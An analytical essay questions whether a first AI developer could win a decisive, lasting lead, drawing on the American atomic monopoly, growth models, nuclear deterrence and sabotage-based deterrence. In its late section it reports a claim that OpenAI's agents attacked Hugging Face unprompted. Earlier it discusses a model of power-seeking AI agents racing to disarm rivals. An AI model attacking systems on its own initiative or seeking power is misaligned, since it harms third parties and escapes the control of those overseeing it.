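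Internal division has destroyed empires that no outsider could defeat. After the Mongol ruler Möngke died in 1259, his brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke fought for the throne, and the empire broke into four parts. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it dissolved in 1991, but they were no use against republics that wanted to leave.

Qin may be the best example of a decisive victory that failed to bring lasting order. It had eliminated every rival kingdom in its state system. When its first emperor died in 210 BCE, two officials forged orders in his name that made his eldest son commit suicide and gave the throne to a younger son. Revolts began the next year, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BCE.

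### The American atomic monopoly

The closest case to a sole holder of a decisive weapon is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. According to figures declassified decades later, it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. It had about 170 only at the end of 1949, after the monopoly was over. President Truman was shocked when the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told him in April 1947 how small the stockpile was.

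Delivering the bombs would have been difficult too. The historian David Alan Rosenberg reports in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the air force kept the bombs in pieces and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry them, all in one unit in New Mexico. Without bases abroad, these aircraft couldn't reach most Soviet targets and return.

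In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But the committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the attack to seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance into western Europe. So the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage, as the term is defined.

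The United States first offered to give up its atomic monopoly if certain conditions were met. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry worldwide, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect all countries. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

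Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons that would require the United States to destroy its bombs within three months. The two governments faced a commitment problem. The American government would not disarm before inspections worked, and the Soviet government would not open its territory while only the Americans had the bomb. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council and went no further.

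Perhaps the Baruch Plan would have failed however it was worded. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

### Why the United States did not strike

Some Americans proposed using the US atomic monopoly to stop other countries from building the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat.

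Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. He hoped it would give in but was willing to accept a war if it didn't. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack. According to a magazine obituary, he said around 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, though it had few weapons and little ability to deliver them to America.

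Truman rejected preventive war. In a September 1950 broadcast, he called it a weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries. His government had already examined the option that April in NSC 68, a secret review of strategy. According to NSC 68, an attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender, Soviet forces would probably be able to overrun most of Eurasia afterwards, and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, and its allies in Europe would have been the first to suffer in a war.

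American leaders also thought they had more time. In 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government that expects to keep its lead for years has little reason to do something terrible now, and it may not learn that the lead is over until it is too late to act. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the fallout a few days later, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

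The Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one that destroyed Nagasaki. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied the design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years, so the monopoly would probably have been short even without it.

Before 1949 the United States lacked both the will and the means to attack, so those years alone can't show whether it would have attacked if it had the means. The next few years help answer that question. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many. That September, President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected preventive war the following year. It remained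 unwilling to attack even with a much larger arsenal, but by then Soviet bombs could have devastated America's allies, so the United States still couldn't have won without risking heavy losses.

This restraint is evidence about two American presidents. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly.

### What the monopoly achieved

The threat of atomic attack gave the United States less influence than its leaders had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the bomb to make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with at the London conference of September 1945. They were as stubborn as before, and the conference ended without agreement. In June 1948 Stalin blocked the land routes to the western half of Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these planes could not carry atomic weapons.

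The monopoly may still have limited what Stalin was prepared to do. His forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, and he lifted the blockade after eleven months. Holloway concludes that the American bomb made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because Stalin did not want to look intimidated. Fear of conventional war with the United States could also explain some of this caution.

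*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay that questions the case for racing, compares the monopoly with a lead in AI. It grants that von Neumann's proposal could in theory have kept the United States supreme, but says it "was never going to happen". It asks whether a country with a year's lead would sabotage its rivals' programmes, license its systems to them, or simply enjoy faster growth before they caught up. The essay argues that the victory would be temporary if the country would refuse every measure that could preserve its lead.

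AI could change this choice by making an attack less horrifying, so a leader who would never have bombed Moscow might still order one. To use his nuclear monopoly against the Soviet programme, Truman would have had to kill enormous numbers of people, and his officers did not know where all the important sites were. A state with much better AI might find a rival's data centres and disable them through their software, perhaps killing nobody.

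The atomic bomb also did not speed up the production of more bombs, which depended on reactors, uranium and time. If AI systems speed up AI research, as the dominance doctrine assumes, a lead of four years, or even one, could be worth much more than it was in 1945. But the United States and China can already destroy each other's cities, whereas the Soviet Union could not have destroyed America's in 1948.

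## Would the first developer gain a decisive lead, and keep it?

The United States lost its atomic monopoly within four years, but the dominance doctrine expects a lead in AI to last. The doctrine rests on four claims: AI will speed up AI research, the first developer will pull further ahead, its lead will turn into wealth and military power, and rivals will be unable to catch up or resist. A decisive strategic advantage requires all four to be true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent.

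Much of the argument goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which expresses the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, optimisation power grows as the system gets smarter. If recalcitrance stays about the same, progress accelerates.

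Bostrom thought that if an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, it would almost certainly have no competitor at the same stage. If the change took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time and none would gain a decisive lead. Over months or a few years, either could happen.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

Economists who study research use a more exact version of Bostrom's ratio. Let r be the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much of it on the same chips. Each doubling then multiplies the time needed for the next one by

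2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress does not accelerate.

Nobody knows what r would be once AI systems did the work, because the existing data come from years when people did it. The formula also leaves out experiments, which researchers run by training models on chips. A company that copies its AI researchers ten thousand times doesn't get any more chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, report a related objection, that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. They accept that better algorithms might escape this problem, provided the gains from them don't diminish as well.

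On the other side, Sytsma's (2026) report for the research organisation RAND, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses estimates that favour acceleration. Recent improvements in AI software have been worth about as much as doubling the available computing power every six months. By the same estimates, automating AI research could make this progress three to six times as fast, with a doubling every one or two months.

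Reports that AI already speeds up research warrant some caution, because people judge their own speed badly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 percent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how much they help now. It is still a reason to measure finished research, rather than rely only on researchers' impressions or counts of how much code AI has written.

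### What a few months' lead is worth

If a rival is L months behind and capability doubles every d months, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable. A four-month lag means a twofold gap if capability doubles every four months, and a sixteenfold gap if it doubles monthly.

The leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two countries' systems double in capability every six months while people do the research, and one country is four months ahead. Its systems are about 1.6 times as capable as its rival's. It then automates its research, and its systems start to double in capability every month. When the rival does the same four months later, the leader's systems are sixteen times as capable, and they stay that far ahead as long as both countries' systems keep doubling monthly. But if the leader's progress levels off, the rival can close the gap in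 four months.

| Capability doubles every | Gap after a 4-month lag | Gap after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

Seven months is a realistic lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In October 2025 it put the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about three months. These estimates compare test scores, and companies may have better systems that they haven't released. At the pace Sytsma describes, a seven-month lead amounts to a little over one doubling, which is hardly enough to conquer a rival. The winner-take-all argument therefore depends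 on the cases in the lower rows of the table.

The case for a decisive lead also assumes that a large gap in capability means a large gap in power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a numbered series of capability levels, and write that people who favour racing seem to assume that AI at some level will overpower everyone at the level just below. But perhaps AI at level 30 could overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A sixteenfold gap is only four doublings, and nobody knows whether that would be enough to overpower a rival.

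A rival can also shorten its lag by stealing the leader's work. If it copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it gets the finished system without having to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think that reaching four or five would take much more than a few months.

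Stolen weights still need chips to run on. Segal reports figures from May 2025 showing that the United States had five times as much AI computing power in clusters as China. If China had stolen the best American model then, it would have matched the United States in quality but could have run only about a fifth as many copies.

Rivals often find it easier to imitate a developer's advances than to steal them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing the model did better when it had more computing power to think with, and Davidson believes the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers a company's model gives to paying customers.

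Automation might end much of this. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do the research inside a data centre, no human will know the important secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe or recruit. The commenter also expects the leader's AI to defend well against hackers. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, the commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

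It seems plausible that secrecy would stop rivals from copying the leader's research, but less likely that it would protect products, because a robot sold abroad can be taken apart. The secrecy would also have to last well beyond the burst of software progress. If that progress levels off while the leader is still building factories, other countries may obtain equally good AI before the leader has turned its advantage into industry.

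### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew much faster than the rest. Davidson considers an extreme version, in which one country comes to produce more than 99 percent of world output. That country could then have a decisive advantage without having attacked anyone.

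His argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and robots for the physical part. An economy can then use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In Davidson's simplest model, a country's output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy, so the larger country always grows faster. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with 60 and 40 units, and the larger one grows at 6 percent a year. After 15 years they have 600 and 100 units. Eighteen months later they have 6,000 and about 118, and the larger country's share has risen from 60 to 98 percent (own arithmetic). Soon afterwards the formula gives an infinite output, so it can describe only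 a limited period.

Davidson then raises objections to his own model. If countries trade, the relevant unit is the trading bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the other three quarters if they trade with one another. The leader must therefore reach half of world output before it can outgrow the rest, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives a share of 73 percent, though the share itself can't grow eightfold from a quarter.

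How long it would take to reach half depends mostly on the difference in growth rates. If a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows by g a year while everyone else grows by h, it reaches half after

t = ln 3 / ln[(1 + g) / (1 + h)]

If the leader grows 30 percent a year and everyone else grows 3 percent, this takes 4.7 years, and reaching 90 percent takes about fourteen. The 30 percent figure comes from Davidson's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (2021), which used it as the threshold for "explosive" growth of the whole world economy. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Aschenbrenner has predicted growth of 30 percent or more, and Amodei something like 10 to 15 percent. In a more modest RAND model, AI able to replace workers entirely would add 3.8 percentage points a year on average, compared with AI that only assists them.

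| Leader's yearly growth (3 percent elsewhere) | Years from a quarter to half of world output |
|---|---|
| 6.8 percent (RAND's average gain) | 30 |
| 10 percent | 17 |
| 15 percent | 10 |
| 30 percent | 4.7 |

All these figures depend on the rest of the world growing at 3 percent throughout. If it took three years to adopt the new technology and then grew at 30 percent too, the leader's share would stop rising at 40 percent. If it grew at 20 percent from the start, the leader would need almost fourteen years to reach half.

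Whether the first developer keeps its lead therefore depends on diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries, which is the objection Davidson finds most convincing. He points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company would earn the most by selling its services to, say, German manufacturers and telling their workers how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making some of their most profitable sales, while Chinese competitors offered to take their place.

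Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to try, because together they produce more than half of world output and already restrict exports of AI chips.

Such a bloc could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop it from splitting. The ideology would have to be strong, because a member that wrongly counted on staying in the bloc would have helped the others outgrow it.

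He also explains how a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and the rest would have to be collected in space. If a country had 90 percent of world output when that became possible, and claimed 90 percent of the energy, other countries could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources. A country with a smaller lead might claim more than its share of world output if reaching space first made it easy to take the remaining energy.

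A single company is a less likely winner. It would need more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. A company that bought $1 trillion of it and doubled its holdings every month would pass that total in nine months. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, and all that time it would have to keep rivals from catching up and its own government from stepping in. He has since said that faster doubling is more plausible than he first thought.

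### Leads that feed themselves

Sytsma asks when a lead grows by itself and when it fades. He models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their computing hardware. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and the gaps in quality (x) and use (z) change like this:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = λ_z·z + ρx

Both λs are negative if the gaps tend to close, because the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader's own market fills up. The other terms work against this. Wider use produces data that improve the AI (β), and better AI attracts more use (ρ). Even if both λs are negative, the lead keeps growing when

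βρ > λₓλ_z

Suppose copying removes 15 percent of the quality gap each year, and the gap in use shrinks by 20 percent a year as the market fills. The right-hand side is then 0.03. If β is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.06 and the lead grows. If β is only 0.1 and ρ is still 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.02 and the lead fades.

A lead can also grow through hardware. The leader earns more from AI, buys more chips with the money, and so can use AI more widely and earn still more. This can happen even when the follower copies the technology freely, because the follower can't afford to run as much AI. The remaining possibility is that better AI directly speeds up AI research, as in Bostrom's argument, in which case λₓ is positive in the model.

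Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameter values and counted a lead as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. In his summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he reports that 40 to 60 percent of the runs produced a decisive lead, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how fast investment adjusted. He concludes that a decisive lead doesn't require exceptional assumptions.

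The results don't support that conclusion very well. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so in about five eighths of his runs the quality gap was set to widen by itself (own arithmetic). Self-reinforcing progress at the frontier played a part in 96 percent of the runs that ended in a decisive lead. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs produced a decisive lead without it, nearly all through hardware.

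The top of that range is also partly a guess. To reach 0.50, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the speed-up from automated research would remain as a lasting gap after rivals copied what they could. That is close to assuming the answer to the disputed question. He says the results describe how such a competition could work and are not calibrated forecasts.

In the model, a decisive lead took a median of about ten years to develop when AI sped up its own research, though some runs took only three, and 14.5 years when it came from accumulation. The follower did better with a weak early response than with a strong late one. If it waited until the leader's income was five times its own and then tried to slow the leader's research and cut off its hardware, it prevented a decisive lead in more than 90 percent of the accumulation cases, but in only 12 percent of the cases where AI sped up its own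 research. The model leaves out military responses, even though a nuclear-armed rival would often have ten years or more to see itself falling behind.

### How Washington and Beijing could gain or lose

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how the two superpowers might each gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. If the most important advantage is having the best models and the chips to run them, the United States is in the stronger position, though it could give some of that advantage away. CNAS (2026) summarises an argument by its researchers Janet Egan and James Sanders that letting companies sell China the H200, an advanced AI chip, threatens one of the main things that set American AI apart.

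China's position improves if putting AI to use matters more than having the best model. Sytsma thinks that China's record of building infrastructure and adopting technology at scale gives it other routes to an advantage. Export controls aimed at frontier AI might then be necessary but not enough. Davidson thinks that China could produce more than half of world output if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. Segal adds that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, although many go to work in the United States.

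The United States also depends on its allies, since its share of world output exceeds half only when theirs is included. Segal reports that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to lead in some part of AI, such as chips, energy or talent, so that they rely less on either superpower. An American government that used its lead to put pressure on them could lose the coalition it would need to outgrow China.

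### From wealth to military dominance

Even a country with an enormous economy would need time to build weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which AI research can't supply without factories. According to Sytsma's sources, a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a large data centre takes 1 to 5.5 years. If a country's factories doubled their output every year, as Davidson once estimated for the period after AGI, its drone production would take five years to reach 32 times the original rate. Rivals could use that time to build more weapons of their own.

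The harder obstacle is the second strike, a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list ways AI might remove it. Better sensors and analysis could make the oceans "transparent" and reveal where missile submarines are. AI might find every mobile launcher on land, or confuse the enemy's commanders with false information at the critical moment. A much better missile defence could shoot down any missiles that survived.

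Each of these would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5 | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

One surviving missile can carry several warheads. If the country also has submarines at sea, the attacker must find and destroy them at the same time as the launchers. Better analysis can't find a submarine if no trace of it reaches a sensor, and seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance. Missile defence would have to stop any missiles launched by the surviving forces. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles, and in tests they had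 hit their targets only a little more than half the time.

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubt that AI will remove nuclear deterrence. A state that has fallen behind in AI can take fairly simple precautions, such as building more missiles and decoys or keeping more submarines at sea. An attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to rely on a simulation and risk losing their own cities if it was wrong.

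The table assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A cyberattack meant to cut a government off from its missiles might disable all of them or none, and then having many launchers would offer little protection. A superintelligence might also find a method that nobody has thought of. No one can rule that out, but it is an argument from ignorance, and it gives no reason to expect the method within a few months of the leader's first breakthrough.

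A lead in AI could be dangerous long before it was decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the mere impression that a rival can find a country's nuclear weapons would undermine deterrence. A government that feared losing its missiles might prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack, and a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

### Who can strike in time?

A leader that means to disarm its rivals has to act before they can protect themselves. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce this to a comparison of times. They model AI agents that seek power for themselves, but the reasoning partly carries over to states. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, D the time the second agent needs to prepare a defence, and L how far the second agent lags behind. The leader ends up alone if

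A < L + D

The formula leaves out how quickly the agents became powerful, because that delays both sides equally. With an average lag of 60 days, six days to prepare an attack and three to prepare a defence, the leader almost certainly wins. With a lag of 15 days and 30 days to prepare an attack, the leader's chance of winning falls to about 0.3 percent.

In another example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more. But the leader has to beat every rival. If it had a 92 percent chance against each of four rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would beat them all only 72 percent of the time (own arithmetic). They also argue that an agent will be more inclined to defend itself if there are many others and it can't be sure it is ahead. Both conditions would make several survivors more likely.

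The model fits nuclear powers less well than it fits newly built AI agents. Russia and China already have arsenals designed to survive a surprise attack, so they don't have to start preparing a defence when the leader makes its breakthrough. For them, D is the time needed to repair whatever weakness the new AI has exposed, and A includes the time needed to build weapons that exploit that weakness.

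Rivals can also attack before the leader is ready. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons for attacking whoever is about to win. If superintelligence would let America neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China has to treat the American project as a threat to its survival. It might decide that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip plants was less risky than waiting.

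Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to beat it. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that size uses too much electricity, equipment and staff to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety. Good security would stop China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

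There is some evidence that people reason this way. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman describe, players who were losing the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought being first brought a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Players don't risk their own cities, so real governments may be more careful. But the exercises suggest that believing in a decisive lead can make people act more dangerously, whether or not the belief is correct.

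Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice (own arithmetic). People who favour racing presumably assume something like the last case, so the example does not settle the disagreement over how much winning alone is worth.

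### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so no state makes the bid. They regard this as a description of how things already stand between the major AI powers, and expect the attacks to escalate roughly in this order:

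1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training of a model, so that the result disappoints and nobody is sure why.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or the power plants that serve them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

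They don't think a state could protect itself by moving its data centres underground. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. To keep the standoff from turning into war, they want governments to state in advance what they would attack and how. They also want data centres built far from cities, and inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. AI systems might do the inspecting, since they could check a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

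Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but a training run that could lead to superintelligence may look much like one that won't. The deterrent fails if a government notices the danger too late, and a false alarm leads it to attack a harmless project. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that American intelligence agencies get better at collecting and analysing information on foreign AI development, which suggests that governments don't yet see as much as MAIM requires.

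Sabotage may also achieve too little, as Peter Wildeford suggests in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert attacks they describe to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. A state that only delays its rival has to keep attacking, and each attack gives the victim another reason to retaliate. AI projects may be even harder to stop if better software lets a developer use fewer chips or spread the work over many sites.

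The nuclear comparison fails in another way. Mutual assured destruction depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival wins. Its ability to do so may shrink as the rival's lead grows, because better AI could also improve the rival's defences against hackers. A state that expects to lose this ability has a reason to attack sooner, perhaps with missiles because hacking no longer works. This is the commitment problem again, and the leader would not solve it by promising not to misuse its lead.

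If MAIM did work, nobody would win the race. The major powers would stay vulnerable to one another, which would protect each from domination, and any peace between them would rest on deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues do not mean the standoff to last for decades. They hope that states will use the time to agree on inspections that would let them develop more capable AI without provoking an attack.

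## What could a winner do with its lead, and would anyone believe its promises?

Suppose no rival sabotages the leader, and it builds AGI a year before anyone else. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a public success would show other governments that AGI is possible and give them some idea of how to build it, so China might declare a national emergency and have its own a year later. Gwern asks people who favour racing what the leader would do in the meantime, and why a government would really do that instead of something easier. Gwern doesn't accept a plan to ask the AI for ideas as an answer if the AI could only suggest measures that the government had already refused to take.

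Most advocates of racing have not said what the winner should do with its lead. In a post on the forum LessWrong, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz found that their recommendations usually end at getting powerful AI before the rival does. He names Amodei as an exception. Without a stated plan, a government that is falling behind has to guess what the leader will do, and it will probably prepare for something bad.

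### The leader's options

A winner's easiest course is to do nothing and let its rivals catch up. Hardly anyone recommends this, but a government that can't agree on anything else will end up doing it. The United States did roughly this after its plan for international control of atomic energy failed.

The leader could instead stop its rivals from finishing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that whoever first had a controllable AGI would need to use it for a "pivotal act" that kept others from building a dangerous one. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, though he said he didn't mean it as a plan. Andrew Critch replied in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that developers who planned such an act would frighten everyone else and make cooperation harder. Yudkowsky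 wanted to prevent extinction, not to rule anyone, but a country whose chips had just been destroyed might think the leader was trying to rule it. The leader would also have to keep monitoring its rivals, because they could build new chip factories.

Aschenbrenner would rather offer rivals a deal of non-interference and shared benefits. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a treaty signed before anyone had won would be unstable. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he writes, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building more. A country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain everything if a few months' lead were decisive. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years before they offer the deal. They could also use some of that lead for safety,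 for example by delaying six months at a critical point.

His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries gave up the bomb in exchange for help with civilian nuclear energy, and American military power backed the arrangement. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. The United States drafted the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union, a rival with which it shared an interest, and neither had defeated the other. The countries that already had the bomb promised to negotiate towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons, while most of the countries that promised never to build any have kept their word.

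The offer would also come at an awkward time. Aschenbrenner expects a strong incentive for first strikes when superintelligence arrives, which is about when an American victory would become clear. He hopes the offer would prevent a desperate attack, but it could do so only if the rivals believed it.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Eventually, he argued, even its adversaries would be better off joining than competing. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape the rules that govern it.

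The two offers conflict. Aschenbrenner would promise to leave the Chinese government alone, while Amodei's coalition would seek support for a strategy that, if fully successful, would remove that government from power. Both offers come from Americans who know the industry well, and Beijing cannot know which policy a victorious United States would follow, if either.

Critics also object to the coalition's premises. The physicist Max Tegmark argues that if the West pursues an entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety until one of them builds an AI that nobody can control. He calls this a "suicide race" in a passage that Mateusz quotes. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* points out that "autocratic" describes how a government treats its own people, and that outsiders should ask whether it is aggressive. That is a fair point about ordinary foreign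 policy, but it is less reassuring about a government with a decisive advantage. The losers of an AI race would be at the winner's mercy, much as a ruler's own subjects are, and Harff found that autocratic rulers were more likely to carry out mass killings during upheavals.

Amodei's emphasis has since changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow down, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposes three steps:

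1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' support.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

He does not want companies to stop training models. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. He also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. These positions are hard to reconcile because ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at only six or seven months.

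They fit together better if China slows down as well, and ChinaTalk gives a reason to expect that it would. Chinese developers save time by imitating American models, and would otherwise be thirteen or fourteen months behind. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead more, but ChinaTalk thinks the United States would probably keep some of it.

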